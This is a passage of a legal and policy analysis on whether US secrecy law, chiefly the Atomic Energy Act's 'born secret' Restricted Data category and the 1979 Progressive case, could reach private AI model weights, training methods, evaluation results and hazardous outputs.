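# Classifying AI Capability Knowledge by Its Content: Legal Reach and Effects on Research

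## What it means to classify information by its content

Governments classify information to restrict who may hold or read it when its disclosure could harm national security. In the United States, most classified information gets that status when an official decides that something the government owns or controls needs protection. Under nuclear law, however, data on certain subjects, such as the design of atomic weapons, are restricted from the moment anyone creates them, even if that person has never dealt with the government. Content-based classification is the general name for rules of this kind, which restrict information because of its subject matter, regardless of who produced it and without a prior official decision about that item.

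Private companies build the leading AI systems and own what they learn. A secrecy rule that depends on government ownership or control does not cover most of that knowledge, but one that depends on subject matter might.

### Secrets that begin with an official's decision

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the rules that federal agencies follow when they classify information. It calls a first decision that information needs protection "original classification", and an official may make one only if four conditions hold. First, the official must have written authority to classify, which comes from the President, the Vice President, or an agency head or other official whom the President has designated. Second, the government must own, produce or control the information, or have someone produce it on its behalf. Third, the information must fall into one of eight categories, among them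 "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". Fourth, the official must determine that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

For a private developer, the ownership condition matters most. The order includes it both among the four conditions and in the definition of "information", which covers only knowledge that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A result that a company reaches with its own money and staff is therefore not "information" in the order's sense, however dangerous it may be. But a government contractor or grantee who originates something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The scope of "control" is less clear because the order does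 not define the word. A model that a company lends to an agency for testing looks like a borderline case.

The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security". This protection is limited because the order does not define basic research and the classifying official judges what is clearly related. Officials also may not classify information when they have significant doubt about the need, but the same clause denies anyone a right to enforce that rule in court.

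Derivative classification decisions far outnumber original ones. The order calls classification derivative when a person summarises or restates classified material in a new document and carries its markings forward. Agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones for fiscal 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, according to Lauren Harper in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

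Obama's order remained in force in August 2026. That month Michael Thomas, director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the federal office that oversees classification, wrote in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order defines the rules for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information. He had signed new procedures, consistent with the order, on 17 August for the panel that hears declassification appeals.

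### Secrets that begin with the subject

The standard example of a content rule is Restricted Data, a category in the Atomic Energy Act that covers data on atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* identifies two features that no other category of US secret has. First, information that fits the definition is classified from its origin without anyone acting to classify it, so lawyers and officials call it "born classified" or "born secret". The government can only remove information from the category. Second, the government does not have to own or control the information. A private person can create Restricted Data and might then have no right to possess it because they lack a security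 clearance. Classification is somewhat less automatic in practice. Quist describes 1998 Energy Department rules that required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to determine personally and in writing that privately generated information was Restricted Data. Obama's executive order on classification leaves Restricted Data to the Atomic Energy Act.

A content rule shifts judgment about what is secret from the official to the author. Under the executive order, a marking on the page shows that it contains a secret, and nobody has to ask whether an unmarked private paper is classified. Under a content rule, the author has to compare the paper with a legal definition before showing it to anyone, perhaps without knowing which details officials regard as sensitive. Quist quotes Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer for an Energy Department contractor, who thought that the words "born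 classified" gave the professional classifier "unanswerable authority".

The definition must also set the limits of its subject, which is hard where science and engineering overlap. Senator McMahon's first draft of the 1946 Act would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. Congress found the line hard to draw, and the final Act controlled both. This original content rule therefore had no exemption for basic research, while the executive order has a loose one. AI would raise the same difficulty, because a new training method can be both a scientific finding and a production technique.

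### Four items from one laboratory

AI capability knowledge means what a developer knows about how to build a powerful AI system or what it can do. It comes in four kinds, and the law does not treat them alike. Imagine a private laboratory that has just trained a powerful model with its own money. Its servers hold four items:

- The weights file. Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that, with suitable software and hardware, let anyone run the model.
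- The training memo. An algorithmic insight is a method or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems cheaper to train or more capable. The memo explains how to train an equally good model for half the money.
- The attack report. An evaluation result records what a model did under test. This one finds that the model can carry out an attack on a computer network, from the first break-in to the theft of files.
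- The weapon transcript. A hazardous output is something a model produces that could itself help a person do grave harm. In the transcript, a tester has drawn design detail for a nuclear weapon out of the model.

While the laboratory works alone, no official can classify any of these four items under the executive order, because the government does not own or control them and nobody made them on its behalf. Their subject matter would not prevent classification. The training memo plausibly counts as a technological matter relating to national security, the attack report resembles the order's category for the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and the transcript concerns weapons of mass destruction.

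Whether the attack report can be classified then depends on who ran the test. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that a June 2026 order directs several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. If government testers put the laboratory's model through that process and reached the same finding as the laboratory, an official could classify the testers' finding because the government produced it, but the laboratory's own report would remain outside the classification order.

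The nuclear content rule sorts the items differently, and it plainly bears on the weapon transcript. The Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model whose output contains instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model assembled them from public sources. If the tester had asked about a pathogen instead, the transcript would not be Restricted Data, which covers only nuclear subjects.

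A model's weights file is hard to classify by its content. Zhang and Henderson suggest that openly released weights might themselves be "born secret" if they hold nuclear information that the public can retrieve. If the developer keeps the weights and can stop the model from giving the information out, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. This tracks the danger reasonably well but fits poorly with the doctrine. Restricted Data has that status from creation, but under this approach the status of an identical file could depend on whether the laboratory later publishes it or how well its filters work. The argument also relies on one preliminary injunction, which a federal trial court granted against *The Progressive* magazine in 1979. Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that the injunction does not bind other courts.

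The training memo and the attack report contain no nuclear data, so the Atomic Energy Act gives no ground for treating them as born secret. A content rule could cover them only if Congress wrote a new definition of restricted information that included AI methods or capabilities.

### Over-classification and the chilling effect

Over-classification means classifying information that does not meet the legal standard, or classifying it at too high a level or for too long. Obama's order requires training in how to avoid over-classification but does not define it, though the order's rules set the standard for each part of this definition. The order expressly prohibits classifying a document to hide a violation of the law, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. An official who is unsure which of two levels applies must choose the lower. Each original classification decision must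 set a date or event for declassification, normally within 10 years and at most 25, with narrow exceptions for confidential human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

The government acknowledges that over-classification is a problem. Congress passed a Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* notes. Official complaints are often about harm to the government's own work. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a public discussion, among board members and others, of how chronic over-classification slows intelligence sharing. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* quotes a memo of 5 October 2026 in which Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of war, wrote that incorrect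 classifications slow innovation "by trapping vital data in stovepipes". Harper, who argues for reform, puts more weight on the harm to the public and to lawmakers, who cannot judge conduct that is hidden from them.

A chilling effect occurs when people abandon lawful research or publication because they fear a rule or cannot tell where it applies. It can happen without any official making a mistake, or acting at all. For example, a university group might drop a lawful study of how AI-enabled attacks work after hearing that AI attack capabilities may become a restricted subject. That decision leaves no document for an auditor to examine, whereas over-classification does. If the government's testers mark their finding about the laboratory's model Top Secret when its release would do no describable damage, an auditor with clearance can check the document against the classification standard.

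Over-classification and fear among outside researchers can each occur without the other. Agencies can over-classify their own files for decades while outside scientists publish freely, and a rule that officials apply correctly can still frighten people who work near its edge. Under a content rule, over-classification can also come from the statute itself. If the statute restricts far too wide a subject, every application may still be legally correct. An audit that compares documents with the legal standard would then find few errors and would not show that the law covers too much.

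Voluntary restraint is different from a chilling effect. In 1940, physicists in the United States held back several papers on nuclear fission, including one measuring how carbon absorbs neutrons, which mattered for reactor design. According to Quist, an admiral at a meeting of the government's uranium committee left the scientists to impose whatever censorship they felt necessary. They withheld the papers because they feared a German bomb, not because a rule deterred them. Likewise, an AI laboratory keeping its training memo private to protect its lead over competitors is not evidence of a chilling effect. Any study of chilling effects has to separate silence caused by a secrecy rule from silence that would have occurred anyway.

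### Legal reach and effect on research

Legal reach concerns whether a content rule does or could cover the four items, and effect on research concerns whether such a rule would suppress useful work. Answering one question does little to settle the other. A statute might lawfully cover the training memo and do great damage to the field, or it might be so narrow that researchers hardly notice it and still fail in court.

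The evidence on legal reach consists of statutes and orders, court rulings, and records of what officials have done. Statutes and orders show what a rule covers as written, and rulings show whether it survives a challenge. The records, which include government action on AI models in 2025 and 2026, show how far officials will press their powers and who complies. They are weaker evidence of what the law permits, because when a company or magazine complies with a demand, no court decides whether the demand was legal. Proposals for new rules show only what the law could become.

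None of that measures the effect on research. Audits can estimate how often officials misclassify the sampled records, but there have been no government-wide counts since fiscal 2017, so nobody can convert an error rate into a reliable number of wrongly classified documents. Even a perfect audit would cover only existing information that someone has marked. For research that people never did or never published, the useful evidence comes from surveys of researchers, records of projects that stopped, and comparisons of publication or patenting before and after a rule took effect, preferably against a similar field that the rule didn't cover. Surveys depend on what people report about their own motives. A comparison between fields depends on how closely they match, and applying its result to AI also requires judging how closely AI research resembles the work that the older rule covered.

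## What the secrecy statutes cover

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and replaced it in 1954. Quist describes the two versions as the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. How far the current Act applies to AI depends on its definition of Restricted Data, the Energy Department's rules, and what a developer has to know before a disclosure becomes a crime. Other statutes also restrict private technical information, but most AI work doesn't meet the conditions that trigger them.

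### The definition and what changed in 1954

The Act's definition of Restricted Data covers "all data concerning" its three nuclear subjects. For weapons, this means data on their design, manufacture or utilisation. The data need not be harmful or new, so a textbook account of how a power reactor uses uranium would qualify if the government had not declassified that subject.

The 1946 definition was nearly the same. It covered the manufacture and utilisation of weapons without mentioning design, and it referred to "fissionable material" and "power" where the 1954 text has "special nuclear material" and "energy". The test for release changed more. Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that then ran the nuclear programme, could release data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defence and security. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy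 Information* reports that the Commission's second director of classification found this hard to conclude, because almost any technical detail might give an adversary some help. The 1954 Act changed the test to "undue risk", which lets officials accept some risk in return for a benefit.

Congress relaxed the test because it wanted companies to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. In 1955 the Commission also began issuing permits that let companies use Restricted Data for civil purposes. The release of information and the permits made it easier for industry to work under the Act, but the definition of Restricted Data stayed about as wide as before.

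### How data leaves the category

The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires the Atomic Energy Commission to determine "from time to time" which data it can publish without undue risk, to declassify those data, and to continuously review the category. The Department of Energy now has this duty. The preamble to its *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the rule that established the current procedures, describes the department's authority over Restricted Data as government-wide.

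The Energy and Defense Departments can jointly move data on the military use of nuclear weapons from Restricted Data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. Military personnel can read data in this category without a special nuclear clearance. The Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence have a similar joint power over information about other countries' nuclear programmes.

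*Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the detailed procedures. The department reviews its classification guides at least every five years, and anyone may propose declassification. A leak does not automatically declassify information, and people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or comment on suspected secrets in the open literature. A developer who finds a plausible bomb design among a model's published answers may therefore be unable to get any cleared physicist to say whether it is accurate.

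Even after a subject is declassified, the department's classification director may restrict new information about it unless that information has already spread widely in the open literature. Quist notes that under earlier interpretations of the Act, the government could not reclassify Restricted Data after releasing it.

### Offences and injunctions

The Act's criminal provisions differ in what the prosecution must prove about a person's state of mind. The table draws on two parts of the U.S. Code, *Communication of Restricted Data* and *Receipt of Restricted Data* with the sections that follow it.

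| Conduct | Who can commit the offence | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life imprisonment; fine of $100,000 |
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use the data for either purpose | 10 years; fine of $50,000 |
| Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life imprisonment; fine of $100,000 |
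| Tampering with certain documents or objects that contain Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life imprisonment; fine of $20,000 |
| Disclosing Restricted Data to an unauthorised person | Present and former federal employees, service members, federal contractors, nuclear licensees, and the contractors' and licensees' employees | Knowing communication, with at least reason to believe that the data are Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorised | Fine of $12,500 |

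A private person with no such federal connection does not commit any of these offences merely by being careless with Restricted Data. Under the statute, the lower standard of "reason to believe" applies only to the communication offence, though Zhang and Henderson summarise communication, receipt and tampering together as if it were enough for all three.

The disclosure offence carries only a small fine, but it may still matter to AI companies because it requires no intent to harm anyone and covers anyone who is or has been a contractor of any federal agency. Its text does not require the data to have come from the contract. A laboratory that has sold its model to an agency would seem to be covered, as would its staff. Staff who recognised the weapon transcript as Restricted Data and knowingly sent it to uncleared colleagues could break the law, even if they only wanted help with a safety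 fault. A court might read the section more narrowly, since Congress seems to have had in mind people the government had admitted to its nuclear work.

The government can also act before publication. Under *42 USC 2280*, if the Commission judges that someone has violated or is about to violate the Act, or a regulation or order under it, the Attorney General may ask a court for a temporary or permanent injunction. For a publisher or laboratory without federal ties, the most likely violation is communicating the data with reason to believe it will cause injury, so the publisher's state of mind matters even without a prosecution. The First Amendment also limits what a court may order.

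### Who decides that private work is Restricted Data

The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must still personally make any decision to classify privately generated information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, current to August 2026, also requires the department to announce each such decision in the Federal Register. The notice need not reveal any details, and it must protect both the private party's interests and national security. Quist dates the first use of this power to June 2001, when the Secretary classified information on a laser process for separating isotopes.

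The director of the department's Office of Classification makes the initial determination for new nuclear information in general. The director considers whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would significantly help an adversary or a terrorist to make a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. The director cannot classify the information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. The rules also presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data and that basic science, including mathematics, physics and engineering, is unclassified.

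Quist doubted that the Act permits this much discretion. If information is classified from birth, an official can decide whether it fits the definition and whether to declassify it, but cannot decline to classify it.

Part 1045 treats new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data as presumptively classified until the classification director decides. But it also allows the department to classify private information "only" through a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. A company could therefore argue that nothing it generates is Restricted Data until one of them signs. The government could reply that the signature only confirms that the information was Restricted Data from the start. Although the government's position is closer to the statute, the company's is closer to the rule, and courts generally expect agencies to follow their own rules.

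These safeguards exist only by regulation. On 29 May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) set a conditional expiry date for Part 1045. The date was five years after the rule was due to take effect in July, and the Secretary could extend it. According to the National Law Review's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the department withdrew the rule on 9 July after adverse comments, but a companion proposal with the same goal could still lead to expiry dates. If Part 1045 lapsed without a replacement, the statutory definition would remain, but private authors would lose the protection of the senior official's signature requirement and the presumption in favour of basic science.

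### When a model's output is Restricted Data

The Act's text supports Zhang and Henderson's claim that a model's output can be Restricted Data. The weapon transcript is data concerning the design of an atomic weapon, and neither the Act nor Part 1045 requires a human author. Part 1045 defines information as facts, data or knowledge, as distinct from the medium that holds them. It also provides for classification by compilation, so a design assembled from public facts could still be Restricted Data.

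Part 1045 would still cover the output only if its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk. A garbled design or an encyclopaedia-level description would probably not meet that standard, but a developer without cleared staff may be unable to tell such an answer from a dangerous one.

The model cannot commit the offence, because the Act's penalties apply to people and legal entities. If a company runs the model on its own servers and returns the answer to a customer, the company most naturally counts as the one communicating the data. The customer has acquired the data, which is a crime only if the customer intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A customer who passes the answer on also communicates the data.

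What the developer must know is less clear. The lesser communication offence requires reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to cause injury or give a foreign nation an advantage, which is a stricter test than believing that someone could misuse them. Zhang and Henderson suggest that developers' own warnings might meet this test. They cite a 2024 statement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it was substantially closer to seeing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from frontier models. In their reading, the court in the 1979 *Progressive* case also assumed that the magazine had the required reason to believe once the government had shown that the article could do harm.

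This is the weakest step in the argument. A general warning about future models does not show that someone held a belief about particular data in a particular answer. The judge in 1979 was also deciding whether to stop a publication temporarily, whereas a criminal court would have to find the required state of mind beyond reasonable doubt.

A company that releases the model after reading the weapon transcript is in a weaker position, because it knows what the model can produce and can expect strangers to ask for it. The law may therefore discourage developers from testing for nuclear knowledge, since a company that never tests has less reason to believe anything about what its model can produce. Either of two measures would reduce this incentive. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to evaluate their models. They also believe that the Energy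 Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear facilities, could subpoena a developer to evaluate a suspect model's outputs.

### Why open and closed weights may differ

Part 1045 distinguishes information from "matter", which includes documents and electronic data in any form. Matter is classified if it "contains or reveals" classified information. A weights file is matter, so it is classified if it contains or reveals Restricted Data. The communication offence is similarly broad, covering any document, model or information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. Congress presumably meant a physical model, since the word appears in a list with sketches, instruments and appliances, but "information" is broad enough to include a weights file.

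If a model's training data included a leaked weapon document and the model can recite it, the weights hold Restricted Data much as a compressed archive would. Another model might learn only open physics and engineering, then work out a design during a long session with simulation software. That design did not exist before the session, so it is hard to maintain that the weights contained it. A physics textbook does not become classified because a gifted reader could derive a weapon from it. Zhang and Henderson note that systems capable of autonomous research raise the question of when a synthesis becomes classified. The case for treating weights as Restricted Data is thus strongest for a model that memorises and weaker for one that reasons well, although the model that reasons well may be more dangerous.

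Zhang and Henderson also suggest that only the weights attributable to the nuclear information might be secret. They would be difficult to find because a neural network spreads what it learns across many weights.

Their distinction between open and closed weights explains who communicates Restricted Data better than it explains what is classified. A filter does not remove anything from the file, so if the weights contain Restricted Data, they would seem to be classified matter even on the developer's server, although storing the file without hostile intent is not among the offences in the table. The filter can stop the data from reaching a customer. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control, because users can run the model without the filter or train its refusals away, and publication may itself communicate whatever the file contains. The developer also cannot recall the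 copies, which could all remain classified because a leak does not automatically declassify anything.

Zhang and Henderson also argue that the Act may displace state laws on nuclear risks from AI, partly because it has no savings clause (a provision that preserves other laws). But the U.S. Code contains one for the Act's criminal provisions, which "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws". This weakens their argument, although a court might read "other laws" to mean only federal ones.

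### The Invention Secrecy Act

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on work that a private person paid for and owns, but only after that person applies for a patent. The patent office screens applications and shows the sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publishing the application or granting the patent would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. The order forbids disclosing the invention and withholds the patent. It lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly. The applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. Wilful disclosure can bring up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the applicant may lose the right to a patent.

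The Act covers only patent applications because it is meant to keep the patent system from publishing dangerous inventions. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in return for a public description, and a secrecy order suspends that exchange. If an inventor never applies, the patent office has nothing to review. The Act also requires a licence to file a patent application abroad for an invention made in the United States, unless six months have passed since a US filing, but this rule too concerns only patent applications.

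A laboratory can therefore keep its training memo as a trade secret, or publish it as a paper, without triggering the Act. If the laboratory applies for a patent on the method, a secrecy order could forbid it to disclose the invention in any form, including in the memo. The weights file and the attack report are not inventions, though an application might describe how the laboratory produced them. The Act is also not a content rule, because it requires an official to judge each application.

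### Unclassified information that private parties must protect

Congress has also restricted some private information by subject without classifying it. In the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted to protect details of how power companies guarded their reactors and fuel. Quist explains that the commission could not classify these details under the executive order then in force because they did not concern a government programme. In 1980 Congress gave the commission the power to restrict them under a new category called Safeguards Information.

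The drafting shows how a few words can change what a content rule covers. An early version would have covered information whose release "could have" a significant adverse effect on public health and safety or on security. A House-Senate conference committee feared that this wording would let the commission withhold information without showing even a slight probability of harm. The committee also considered "is likely to", but thought that this would require better than even odds of harm. Congress settled on "could reasonably be expected to have".

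Sensitive Security Information, a comparable category in transport, covers security plans, vulnerability assessments and similar material whose disclosure would harm transport security. The rules bind airlines, airports, ship operators and others who handle this material. Both categories depend on existing regulations that identify which facilities and people have something to protect. An AI laboratory might come under them if it worked on a reactor's guard plan or an airport's screening system, but general AI research would not.

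National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in September 1985, protects the openness of fundamental research. It defines this as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, excluding proprietary research and industrial development. Its policy is that the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the means of control is classification, unless statutes provide otherwise.

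This offers little protection to a private laboratory. A training memo the laboratory keeps to itself is proprietary, and the laboratory did the work without federal money. A university group that found the same method with a federal grant and meant to publish it would have a much better claim to protection. But the directive is presidential policy, so a later president could withdraw it, and it does not override the Atomic Energy Act or any new statute Congress might pass.

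### Whether any existing law reaches AI research in general

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a scheme under which agencies could classify AI research, including private research. They treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent and do not suggest that the Act already covers AI. They conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation, based on the major questions doctrine and other principles of administrative law. Under that doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress.

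The conclusion would probably hold even without the doctrine. "Atomic weapons" does not include AI models on any ordinary reading, and the Invention Secrecy Act does not cover a paper that nobody submits in a patent application. The doctrine matters more for statutes with looser wording, because it discourages courts from reading large new powers into them.

The Defense Production Act is the most likely candidate. It lets the President put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders, allocate scarce materials and services, support production and collect information about industry. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that relied on the Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A duty to report information to the government does not require a developer to withhold it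 from everyone else. The Act protects confidential business information that the government collects, but it has no provision for classifying what a company knows.

Mark and Scher concede that emergency powers may let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the broadest of the economic emergency statutes, covers property and transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and it exempts many informational materials. It is therefore a poor basis for a domestic secrecy rule, though it might support a narrower restriction on dealings with foreigners. Export law can also restrict the release of some technology to foreign nationals.

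The major questions doctrine may also be weaker in national security cases. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, concurring in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), wrote that the Supreme Court had not applied it in national security or foreign policy contexts. Lower courts have disagreed over whether the doctrine limits the President as well as agencies. A government lawyer could use both points to defend a broad reading of an old statute, but the statute's wording would still have to support that reading.

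Mark and Scher's analysis is preliminary. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, published a version as Mark (2025), *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, and noted that the subject is outside its team's expertise and that the paper is a starting point. Still, the wording of the statutes supports Mark and Scher's main conclusion that agencies need new legislation before they can classify private AI research as such.

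The table applies the statutes to the laboratory's four items, assuming that it works alone with its own money.

| Item | Atomic Energy Act | Invention Secrecy Act | Safeguards Information and Sensitive Security Information | Defense Production Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file | Possibly, if the file contains or reveals Restricted Data; strongest where the model has memorised them | No; the file is not an invention | No, unless it contains protected security details | May support a duty to report; no power to classify |
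| Training memo | No; it contains no nuclear data | Only if the laboratory applies for a patent on the method | No | May support a duty to report; no power to classify |
| Attack report | No, unless it includes Restricted Data | No; a test result is not an invention | Only if it reveals protected details of nuclear or transport security | May support a duty to report; no power to classify |
| Weapon transcript | Probably, if the design detail is accurate and the government has not declassified it | Only if someone applies for a patent on what it describes | No; a weapon design is not a facility's security plan | May support a duty to report; no power to classify |

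## What courts have said about restraining private technical speech

Congress could pass a law that makes AI methods or capabilities secret, but the First Amendment would limit how the government enforced it. US courts presume that a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, is unconstitutional. Only one court has examined in any detail whether the born-secret doctrine can justify such a ban, in a 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. No appeals court ruled on that decision. The closest rulings on software concern encryption code.

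### The test for a prior restraint

The foundational Supreme Court case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A state law let judges close newspapers that they found malicious, scandalous and defamatory, and a prosecutor used it against a Minneapolis weekly that had accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Court struck the law down 5–4 but left room for exceptions, including one for military information in wartime, such as the sailing dates of troop transports.

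In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. Its short unsigned opinion held only that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints. Lawyers now quote the test from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher credit the phrase to the unsigned opinion, giving it more authority than it has.

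Stewart and White both believed that publishing some of the documents would harm the country, but still voted to allow it. Their test required more than likely harm. White and Justice Thurgood Marshall also stressed that Congress had not authorised the courts to stop publications of this kind. The Atomic Energy Act does authorise injunctions, so the government had a stronger case eight years later.

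### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer who opposed nuclear weapons, spent 1978 trying to work out the design principle of the hydrogen bomb without access to classified information. Morland (2005) described his sources in a talk published in the *Cardozo Law Review*. He read encyclopaedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who helped invent the bomb. A student at a physics seminar in Alabama gave him a lead. He interviewed five prominent experts, but each either did not know the secret or would not help. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, gave him $500 for travel, and he took unclassified guided tours of six of the seven factories that made the bomb's components. A veteran of the wartime bomb project gave him the decisive hint at Los Alamos by commenting on one of the encyclopaedia drawings.

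Morland wanted to promote disarmament and provoke a test case against the Atomic Energy Act. The government learned of the article because an editor sent the drawings to a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who passed them to Washington. The magazine also sent the Energy Department a copy in February 1979 and asked it to check the technical details. Officials concluded that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless a court intervened. The government sued, and in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal trial judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order and then a preliminary injunction against publishing the disputed parts.

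James Goodale, the *New York Times*'s lawyer in the Pentagon Papers case, explained in *‘Born Classified’* (1979) that under the born-secret doctrine the government only had to show that Morland's article met the definition of Restricted Data and that the publisher had the required state of mind. The government did not need to show that Morland had leaked a classified document, which it could not claim.

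The government argued that it could classify facts from the public domain if collecting and combining them created a threat of immediate, direct and irreparable harm. It also argued that Morland's article contained a core of information that nobody had published before. Only the first argument would let officials restrict an article in which every individual fact was already public.

The experts disagreed about what was public. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, swore that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in the manuscript. In an affidavit reproduced in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a member of the editorial board of the journal *Nuclear Fusion* said he believed that a person with an ordinary knowledge of physics could deduce the principles from widely available information.

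Warren sided with Bethe. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public realm, and he added that Morland had needed skill to pick out and combine the relevant facts. Because of the first finding, he never had to decide whether a compilation of wholly public facts can be secret. Anyone who cites the case to show that it can, including against a model that assembles a weapon design from open sources, is relying on the government's argument and some sympathetic remarks by the judge.

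The judge accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. But it might help a medium-sized country avoid fruitless lines of research and get the bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe freedom of the press, which a court could later correct, while wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. Because of this "disparity of risk", he treated the article as the modern equivalent of publishing troop movements in wartime.

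Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers case on three grounds: the documents were historical, the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment, and no statute like the Atomic Energy Act had applied. The statutory distinction is sound and answers the concern White and Marshall had raised, but Warren weakened his reliance on it by writing in his formal conclusions that the danger would justify an injunction even if Congress had not authorised one. He was wrong about embarrassment, because Stewart and White had accepted that some disclosures would do real harm.

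The opinion is weakest where it applies Stewart's test. Judge Warren found that the article "could" speed up another country's programme, and then concluded that publication "will" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A country building a bomb some years earlier is a grave danger, but the harm is neither certain nor immediate. In effect, Warren multiplied a modest probability by an enormous loss. That is a reasonable way to think about catastrophic risk, but Stewart's test does not allow it, because it requires that the damage will "surely" result. If later courts followed Warren's approach, the government could restrain speech about any technology whose worst case was bad enough, whereas under Stewart's it could hardly ever do so.

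The injunction also made the case hard to argue. Morland and the editors chose not to seek security clearances, so they could not read the secret court filings or talk freely with their own lawyers about them. Erwin Knoll, the editor, gave an example in a recording archived by MPR (1979), a public radio network. A *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had written an article on thermonuclear weapons after a week in public libraries, and the order barred Knoll from saying whether the article was accurate.

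Disclosures by other people soon made the injunction pointless. In May 1979 a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapons report on an open shelf at the Los Alamos library. The government argued that a reader would need Morland's article to understand the report, and the injunction stayed in place. The Energy Department classified a letter in which physicists at Argonne National Laboratory listed public sources, but seven newspapers printed it, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, set out his own theory of the bomb in a letter to a senator. The *Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, printed the letter in full on 16 September, according to *Wrestling with Leviathan*. The government dropped its case as moot, meaning the court had nothing useful left to decide.

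The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) on 1 October in a one-word order. *The Progressive* printed the article unaltered in its November issue and a page of corrections a month later. Morland, who wrote the article, says the ideas the government had tried to suppress turned out to be wrong. He is not neutral, but few writers volunteer that their best-known article was mistaken. His admission casts doubt on the judge's finding that the article was more accurate than anything in the public literature.

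The ruling has little weight as precedent. It does not bind other courts, and a preliminary injunction decides only that the government is likely to win. The government has had chances to test the doctrine again. In 2015 the Energy Department asked the physicist Kenneth Ford to make extensive changes to a book on the hydrogen bomb, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015), it did not try to compel him or to block publication.

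### Encryption code

In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export strong encryption software, and posting the software online could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper describing the method, along with the source code, the version programmers write and read. The State Department refused permission for both, according to Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024).

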